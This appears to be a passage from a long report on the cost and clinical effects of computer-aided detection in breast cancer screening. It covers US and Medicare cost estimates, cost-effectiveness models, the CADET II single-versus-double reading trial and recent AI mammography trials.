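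The table shows part of the cost of each additional cancer, based on four sources described earlier. It uses the 2003 fee for all four, so only the clinical results differ. The pooled estimate by Noble and colleagues counts recalls and biopsies among healthy women only.

| Per 1,000 screens | Noble and colleagues | Morton and colleagues | Fenton and colleagues, 2007 | Lehman and colleagues, adjusted |
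|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added recalls | 11.9 | 9.3 | 31 | −4 |
| Added biopsies | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.9 | – |
| Additional cancers | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Recalls per additional cancer | 24 | 25 | 620 | no additional cancers |
| Fees per additional cancer | $38,000 | $51,000 | $383,000 | no additional cancers |

Among the first three columns, added recalls differ about threefold and additional cancers differ tenfold. The estimates of CAD's cost per additional cancer therefore differ mainly because of how many cancers it found.

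### Where the figure of 157 recalls comes from

Fenton and colleagues estimated in their 2007 article that CAD led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer, which might be DCIS. The calculation is in a supplementary appendix, but both numbers also appear in the article's main results. They did not publish the figure of 620.

Sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points at the seven facilities that adopted CAD. Across the whole study, about 5.5 of every 1,000 mammograms came from women with cancer, so the rise in sensitivity amounts to 0.197 additional cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms, or one in about 5,100. Recalls rose by 31 per 1,000 mammograms and biopsies by 2.9, which is 157 additional recalls and 15 additional biopsies for each additional cancer detected.

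The detection rate rose only from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. Dividing the 31 additional recalls per 1,000 by that 0.05 increase gives 620 recalls for each additional cancer, and dividing the 2.9 additional biopsies gives 58. Using one more decimal place in the detection rates lowers the 620 to about 570.

The two methods disagree because cancer was slightly less common among the women screened after CAD arrived. Before CAD, 5.16 of every 1,000 mammograms at the seven facilities came from women with cancer, compared with 5.00 afterwards. Radiologists found a larger share of the cancers with CAD. If cancer had remained as common as before, this rise in sensitivity would have added about 0.19 detected cancers per 1,000 mammograms, close to the 0.197 on which the published estimate is based.

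That is a good reason to prefer 157 to 620, since CAD is unlikely to have made cancer rarer. But the estimate assumes that the rise in sensitivity was real, and the rise was not statistically significant (P = 0.32). With 438 cancers before CAD and 156 afterwards, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 10. A 10-point gain would mean about 57 recalls per additional cancer. If sensitivity did not change, the extra recalls would have found no additional cancers, and if it fell, radiologists would also have missed more cancers.

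### Dividing by a number close to zero

The added recalls in the 2007 study are well established, but the additional cancers are not, so the estimated cost per additional cancer is uncertain. That cost grows without limit as the number of additional cancers approaches zero, and it is meaningless if computer-aided detection led to fewer cancers being found.

In the 2011 study, the raw recall rate rose by 5 per 1,000 while the raw detection rate fell by 0.4 per 1,000. Dividing the change in recalls by the change in detections gives −12.5 recalls per additional cancer. A program that found more cancers with fewer recalls would also have a negative ratio, even though it improved on both measures. Lehman and colleagues reported adjusted rates with 4 fewer recalls and 0.04 fewer cancers detected per 1,000. Those changes give a positive ratio of 100 recalls per additional cancer, although there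 were no additional cancers.

Noble and colleagues' ratio looks much steadier. Their 95% interval of 30 to 80 additional cancers per 100,000 women gives 15 to 40 recalls for each additional cancer. This is partly because the sequential design cannot show a loss of cancers.

Subtracting CAD's cost from the value of any additional cancers it finds avoids the problem. Suppose a health service would pay $50,000 (an invented figure) to find one more cancer. To cover its fees alone, CAD would have to find 0.38 more cancers per 1,000 screens at the 2003 rate, or 0.14 at the 2015 rate. Those are gains of about 9% and 3% over a baseline of 4.1 per 1,000. The interval in Lehman and colleagues' study runs from roughly a 16% loss to a 15% gain, so it includes both gains. Their best estimate is that CAD found no more cancers, but the study could not exclude a gain large enough to justify a $7 fee.

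### The national estimates

Fenton and colleagues calculated in 2007 that using CAD throughout the United States could add about $550 million a year, or 18%, to the cost of screening mammography. The estimate includes CAD fees and the diagnostic tests that follow the added recalls. It implies an annual cost without CAD of about $3.1 billion.

The cost of each additional cancer detected depends heavily on the large rise in recalls at the seven facilities, which was 31 per 1,000. The 2011 study found a rise of only 5 to 7 per 1,000, and the adjusted digital results showed no rise. With these smaller increases, extra testing would cost correspondingly less, although insurers would still pay the fees for computer-aided detection.

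Lehman and colleagues' figure of over $400 million a year covers fees alone. It is based on the 25.8 million CAD readings a year calculated earlier from FDA and Consortium data. If every insurer had paid Medicare's $7 per reading, the total would have been about $180 million, and at $20 it would have been about $515 million. The total comes to $400 million if the average fee was $15.50, as it would be if about a third of readings cost $7 and the rest $20. The estimate therefore depends on what private insurers paid, which is much less well documented than Medicare's rate.

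Medicare's own spending is easier to trace. Fenton and colleagues analysed it in a research letter that The ASCO Post's *Effect of Computer-Aided Detection in Mammography Screening on Cost and DCIS Diagnosis* places in two different journals. It appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 27 October 2014, according to the citation in PharmacoEcon Outcomes News' *Computer-aided detection worth the cost in the US?* (2014). From 2001 to 2009, CAD cost Medicare about $279 million:

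| What Medicare paid for | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for CAD | $163.4 million | 59% |
| Added tests and procedures | $53.8 million | 19% |
| Treatment of added DCIS | $61.7 million | 22% |

The fees are the most certain part of the total because they don't depend on whether CAD changed anyone's diagnosis. The other two rows depend on how much testing and treatment the researchers attributed to CAD. For 2009, they attributed 18.2% of diagnostic mammograms, 5.3% of breast ultrasound scans, 7.4% of biopsies and 11.9% of DCIS diagnoses to it.

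These percentages match a standard formula for the share of events due to an exposure:

Share due to CAD = p(k − 1) ÷ [1 + p(k − 1)]

Here p is the share of mammograms read with CAD, and k is the event's frequency with CAD divided by its frequency without it. In 2009, p was 79.7%. For k, the researchers apparently used the odds ratios from their 2013 Medicare study. AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study* gives these as 1.28 for diagnostic mammography, 1.07 for ultrasound and 1.10 for biopsy. For diagnostic mammography, 0.797 × 0.28 is 0.223, and 0.223 ÷ 1.223 is 18.2%. The same calculation with the other two odds ratios, and with the 17% rise in DCIS, matches the remaining percentages just as closely.

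The letter applies the earlier study's results, with their weaknesses, to a larger population, so it is not new evidence that CAD caused more biopsies or DCIS diagnoses.

According to the letter, 4,612 more Medicare patients had treatment for DCIS over the nine years because of CAD. Dividing the total cost by that number gives about $60,000 per additional patient, of which some $13,400 was for treatment. These DCIS cases are the best available count of additional cancers, since the 2013 study found no clear change in the total number of invasive cancers. Whether Medicare got good value depends on how many of these patients needed treatment.

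If clinics had used CAD on every Medicare screening mammogram, it would have cost more than $67 million a year, or about 7% of Medicare's spending on breast screening, well below the 18% that Fenton and colleagues had estimated for the whole country. The letter's estimate is based on a much smaller increase in testing, and Medicare's fee had probably fallen too. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* puts Medicare's CAD screening fees for 2008 at $33.7 million, or about $7.80 for each of that year's 4.31 million claims, compared with a fee of $19.13 in 2003. Part of the difference may be due to hospital payments not included in the $33.7 million.

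### What the higher spending bought

Cary Gross of Yale University and colleagues studied what made breast screening as a whole expensive for Medicare. They found that screening and the tests it led to cost traditional Medicare $1.08 billion a year in 2006 and 2007. Of this, $723 million was for screening and $359 million for following up suspicious findings, according to AuntMinnie's *New technologies drive Medicare breast screening costs higher* (2013). Women aged 75 and over accounted for $410 million.

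Spending per woman ranged from $42 to $107 across regions. CAD accounted for 18% of the difference between the most and least expensive regions, compared with 47% for digital mammography and 21% for biopsies.

Women in the expensive regions were 78% more likely to be diagnosed with early-stage cancer, but no less likely to be diagnosed with stage IV cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body. The researchers suggested that some of the early cancers might be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. They had only two years of outcomes, and the expensive regions differed in much more than their use of CAD. Gross told AuntMinnie that measuring overdiagnosis had not been the study's goal.

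The same group then compared two samples of older women, one from 2001–2002 and the other from 2008–2009. AuntMinnie's *Study: Older women don't benefit from new breast technology* (2014) reports that CAD use rose from 3.2% to 33.1% and the average cost of a screening mammogram from $75 to $101. Early-stage cancers went from 2.45 to 2.57 per 1,000 women per year, which could easily be chance (P = 0.41). Biopsies fell from 20 to 17 per 1,000 women, though CAD's critics would expect a rise. Digital mammography also spread over these years, so neither result isolates the effect of CAD.

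### The model that judged CAD good value

Karen Lindfors, chief of breast imaging at the University of California, Davis, reached a much more favourable conclusion in a model presented in November 2004 and published in 2006. The model compared three hypothetical groups of women aged 40 to 79: one screened with CAD, one screened without it and one not screened. Lindfors and colleagues measured cost per year of life saved, which is a better measure than cost per cancer because finding a cancer helps a woman only if it changes her outcome.

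Screening without CAD cost $16,023 per year of life saved, compared with no screening. Diagnostic Imaging's *CAD falls within cost-effectiveness range* (2004) gives a cost of $19,508 with CAD and an increase of 19%. That cost doesn't match the percentage, but $19,058 would, so the article probably transposed two digits. Either amount was within the range usually accepted for medical procedures.

Lindfors's model used Medicare's full $19.13 fee, so the fee does not explain its more favourable result. The model took its CAD results from Freer and Ulissey's study in Plano, where detection rose by 19.5% and the share of cancers found at stage 0 or I rose from 73% to 78%. This was the largest gain in any of the main clinical studies, and the model assumed that it would last and save lives.

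The cost of each year of life saved by CAD depends heavily on how much it improves detection. As a rough calculation, if we assume that CAD itself adds a year of life for every $19,058 spent, and that the years saved shrink in proportion to the gain in detection while its cost stays the same, the cost per year of life would rise to about $49,000 with the 7.6% gain found by Morton and colleagues. It would be about $186,000 with a 2% gain, as in Gromet's study. If CAD neither found more cancers nor found them earlier, it would save no years of life.

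Lindfors recognised how sensitive the result was, but stressed that it could improve. Tommy Cupples, whose South Carolina programme had reported more small cancers with CAD, was about to publish a cost of $7,933 per year of life saved. The 2013 Medicare study found a shift to earlier stages, which gives this optimism some support, but the 2011 study found no such shift.

A similar model of newer AI software was less favourable. In *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, Andersen, Kunst and Richman estimated that the software would modestly reduce deaths but cost $303,279 for each added year of life in full health, partly because it leads to more DCIS diagnoses.

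### What women paid

None of the American spending estimates includes a dollar value for women's worry or time. According to Breastcancer.org's *Computer-Aided Detection Mammograms Finds Cancers Earlier but Increases Risk of False Positives* (2013), a false alarm usually means more visits and tests, sometimes a biopsy, and the stress of a possible cancer diagnosis.

Fenton and colleagues estimated 157 recalls and 15 biopsies per additional cancer, so about nine in ten of the extra recalls end without a biopsy. For most of these women, the burden is a return visit and the wait for it. If each visit took half a day, the 157 visits would take about 79 days in total.

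False alarms also accumulate because women return for screening every year. At the seven facilities in the 2007 study, the share of healthy women with a positive mammogram rose from 9.8% to 12.8% with computer-aided detection. At those rates, a healthy woman would average 1.3 false alarms over ten yearly screens instead of 1.0. Lehman and colleagues' study of digital mammography found no increase after adjustment, so this harm may have been largely confined to the film era.

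The added DCIS is harder to dismiss because it appeared in both the 2013 Medicare study and the digital one. In AJMC's *Computer aided mammograms increase Medicare cost burden*, Fenton warned that CAD might be causing "a lot of unnecessary breast surgery and radiation in older women". But treating DCIS can also prevent a lethal invasive cancer, in which case the $13,400 spent on treatment may avoid a larger bill later.

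Doctors cannot yet tell which lesions will stay dormant. *Three-Dimensional Models*, a 2025 review of laboratory methods for studying DCIS, estimates that up to a third of the lesions found by routine mammography in women without symptoms are overdiagnosed. At that rate, about 1,500 of the 4,612 additional Medicare patients would have had treatment they did not need. The true number could be higher, because the estimate covers all lesions found by screening, including invasive cancers, while these patients had DCIS and were mostly over 65. It could also be lower, because a third is the upper end of the review's estimate. No study has followed the women whose DCIS was found because of CAD to see how many benefited.

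## CAD as a replacement for the second radiologist

In American clinics, one radiologist read each mammogram with or without CAD, so clinics that paid for the software saved no labour to offset its cost. In Britain, where two readers judge each mammogram, researchers tested whether one reader with CAD could replace both.

The British programme was short of readers. In the University of Aberdeen's *Mammograms read by computers will boost cancer detection and reduce doctors' workload*, Stephen Duffy of Cancer Research UK said that some areas, which should invite women every three years, had too few readers to do so. The programme also planned to extend screening from ages 50–70 to 47–73.

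### Reader minutes per 1,000 screens

Suppose reading a mammogram takes r seconds and checking the CAD marks takes another c seconds. In a clinic with one reader, CAD adds c seconds. In a programme with two readers, replacing the second with CAD saves r seconds and adds c, so it saves time if c is less than r.

The table gives the totals in minutes per 1,000 screens. The first row uses the times that Khoo and colleagues measured on British film mammograms, and the last row uses times from Tchou and colleagues in Texas. The middle row combines the 58.5 seconds per reading that Guerriero and colleagues assumed for digital mammograms with Khoo's 20 seconds for CAD.

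| Seconds to read, and to check marks | One reader | One reader with CAD | Two readers | Adding CAD to one reader | Replacing the second reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 20 | 417 | 750 | 833 | +333 | −83 |
| 58.5 and 20 | 975 | 1,308 | 1,950 | +333 | −642 |
| 118 and 23 | 1,967 | 2,350 | 3,933 | +383 | −1,583 |

CAD adds about six hours to single reading in every row, but the time it saves a double-reading programme depends on reading speed. Khoo's readers were so quick that checking the CAD marks would take up four-fifths of the time saved by dropping the second reader. At the Texas speed, the programme would save 40% of its reading time. These totals exclude the time spent settling disagreements in double reading and the staff time for any extra recalls.

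### One reader with CAD against two readers

Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen led the main British test, the Computer-Aided Detection Evaluation Trial II (CADET II), published in 2008 as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*. The researchers randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both. Yee (2008) gives the numbers for each group in *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*.

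| | Double reading only | Single reading with CAD only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women assigned | 1,152 | 1,182 | 28,723 |
| Cancers found | 12 | 8 | 227 |
| Cancers per 1,000 | 10.4 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

The first two groups had too few cancers to compare. The main results come from the third group, in which 28,204 women had complete data and each woman served as her own control. The comparison depends on the cancers that only one method found, since those found by both don't show which method is better. Like a sequential-reading study, this matched-pair design is much more precise than comparing separate groups.

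| Women read both ways | Double reading | Single reading with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 227 | 199 (87.7%) | 198 (87.2%) |
| Cancers that only this method found | 29 | 28 |
| Recall rate | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 21.1% | 18.0% |

CADET II, an equivalence trial, tested whether one radiologist using CAD performed about as well as two radiologists. The two methods found almost the same number of cancers, and the tumours that each found alone were similar in type, size and grade. But a quarter of the cancers were found by only one method, so a switch to CAD would change which women had their cancers missed.

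As in Morton and colleagues' study, the detection percentages overstate sensitivity because they leave out cancers that both methods missed.

Single reading with CAD led to about five more recalls per 1,000 women than double reading, a statistically significant increase. Arbitration in double reading may partly explain the difference. When the two readers disagreed, a third reader or a pair of readers decided, according to NEJM Clinician. Gilbert told Yee that programmes using CAD should also have arbitration, to keep recalls low.

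### What equivalence implies for American screening

The trial investigators wrote that their results were "applicable to programs in which double reading is standard practice", as quoted by HealthDay. Where single reading was standard, they said only that CAD had the "potential" to raise detection to the level of double reading. The University of Aberdeen press release made the stronger claim that single readers in countries such as the United States "will be even more effective" with CAD.

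The claim that CAD helps a single reader find more cancers rests on two others, that two readers find more cancers than one and that one reader with CAD finds as many as two. CADET II could not test it directly because no group had a single reader working without CAD.

How much CAD adds to a single reading is uncertain. ecancer's *Study shows that computer-aided detection has a role to play* cites a meta-analysis in which double reading increased detection by 10%. If the same were true in the trial, one reader alone would have found about 181 of the 227 cancers, and CAD would have added 17. But the trial's 95% confidence interval for the difference between CAD and double reading runs from 17 fewer cancers with CAD to 15 more. At the lower end, CAD would have added nothing to a single reading.

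The readers also differed from those in ordinary American practice. All had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, and some were specially trained radiographers. American radiologists also recall far more women, so they may already act on many of the doubtful spots that a British reader would act on only after a CAD prompt.

American clinics needed to know whether a single reader did better with CAD than without it. The large US cohort studies compared the two without randomisation and found no clear gain in total cancers detected with CAD.

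### Whether the time saved paid for CAD

Guerriero and colleagues, who included Gilbert, used the trial to estimate what the switch would cost the British programme. Detection was effectively equal, so they mainly asked whether one reader with CAD was cheaper than two readers. They valued reading time at £71.35 an hour, an average for radiologists and the lower-paid staff who also read mammograms, and assumed that clinics already had digital equipment.

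The table shows the change in cost per 1,000 women when CAD replaces the second reader, in 2007–08 prices.

| | Large unit (30,000–40,000 women a year) | Medium unit (20,000–30,000) | Small unit (5,000–20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | −£1,176 | −£1,176 | −£1,176 |
| Equipment and upgrades | £475 | £496 | £764 |
| Maintenance | £144 | £148 | £217 |
| Training | £20 | £20 | £20 |
| Extra recalls | £764 | £764 | £764 |
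| Net cost | £227 | £253 | £590 |

The article gives £717 for extra recalls in small units, but this appears to be a mistake, because its total of £590 is correct only if that figure is £764.

The value of the time saved exceeded the cost of equipment, maintenance and training in units of every size, by £175 to £537 per 1,000 women. This surplus did not cover the extra recalls, which cost an average of £153 per assessment visit. A large unit would break even if CAD added about 3.5 recalls per 1,000 women instead of 5.

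The model probably overstates the time saved because it uses the same reading time, 58.5 seconds, with and without CAD. An extra 20 seconds per mammogram would cost £396 per 1,000 women and raise a large unit's net cost from £227 to about £620.

If radiologists did all the reading, CAD would save a large unit £320 per 1,000 women instead of adding to its costs, because radiologists' time is more expensive. If only breast clinicians and advanced practitioners did the reading, CAD would cost the unit £849 per 1,000 women. When the researchers varied the main assumptions together, they estimated an 8% chance that CAD would save money in large units and a 4% chance in small ones.

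Gilbert had earlier presented a much more favourable analysis. AuntMinnie's *UK study finds mammo CAD can save money* reports savings of $4,759 per 1,000 women in high-volume units and $4,163 in low-volume ones. Even at two dollars to the pound, the high-volume saving exceeds the entire cost of double reading in the published model, about £2,350 per 1,000 women, so the two analyses must have used very different inputs. Taylor and colleagues had also concluded in 2005, from their own experiments, that CAD would increase costs in the British programme.

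A programme that cannot hire enough readers might still accept a higher cost. Under the published assumptions, CAD frees about 16 hours of reading per 1,000 women, and a large unit would break even if it valued each hour at £86. If checking the CAD marks takes 20 seconds, CAD frees less than 11 hours, and the break-even value rises to about £131 an hour.

Arbitration might reduce the cost of recalls, but Guerriero and colleagues warned that CAD makes too many false marks for a second reader to review every disagreement between reader and software. Doing so would amount to double reading with CAD. Having a second reader review only the planned recalls would require about 39 extra readings per 1,000 women, but might also cancel some recalls of women with cancer. CADET II did not test this approach.

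### The 2012 review of the evidence

*Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* was part of a broader review commissioned by the Swedish Council on Health Technology Assessment, a government agency. Its reviewers screened 1,049 abstracts, read 53 articles in full and kept four studies that compared one reader using CAD with two readers.

| Study | Screens | Cancers found, one reader with CAD and two readers | Recall rate, one reader with CAD and two readers |
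|---|---|---|---|
| CADET II | 28,204 | 7.02 and 7.06 per 1,000 | 3.9% and 3.4% |
| Gromet | 231,221 | 4.20 and 4.46 per 1,000 | 10.6% and 11.9% |
| Georgian-Smith and colleagues | 6,381 | 2.0 and 2.4 per 1,000 | 7.87% and 7.93% |
| Khoo and colleagues | 6,111 | 91.5% and 98.4% of known cancers | 6.1% and 5.0% |

In every study, one reader with CAD found slightly fewer cancers than two readers, but no difference was statistically significant. At Gromet's American practice, the second radiologist had raised the recall rate from 10.2% to 11.9%, so replacing that radiologist with CAD lowered it. In the two British studies, however, CAD led to more recalls than double reading.

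The reviewers rated CADET II as moderate in quality and the other three as low. They concluded that the evidence was "insufficient" to determine whether one reader with CAD was at least as accurate as two, or whether switching was cost-effective. Their reservations about CADET II included its very experienced readers, its use of scanned film and its incomplete follow-up for missed cancers.

Although the trial was large and randomised, the wide confidence interval supports some caution. The reviewers also pointed out that a single reader has no colleague to discuss doubtful cases with, and that programmes would still have to train new radiologists.

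### AI that decides which mammograms need two readers

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to remove the second reading for most women. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to this system or ordinary double reading. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI was therefore no worse within the trial's 20% margin, but the reduction could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In earlier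 analyses, screening with AI required 44% less reading work and detected 29% more cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

No randomised trial of AI added to single reading in the United States appears to have reported yet. One such trial, PRISM, aims to include about 400,000 mammograms, according to UCLA Radiology's *UCLA leads $16 million PRISM trial testing the use of artificial intelligence* (2026). Allegretto's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* describes a comparison by Johns Hopkins researchers of screening before and after radiologists started using AI. Recalls went from 12.3% to 12.8% and detection from 6.7 to 7.0 per 1,000, but neither change was significant. Hall's *Large Mammography Study Shows AI-Aided DBT Bolsters Cancer Detection* (2026)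 describes a retrospective study of over 100,000 examinations in which AI was associated with higher detection but not more recalls.
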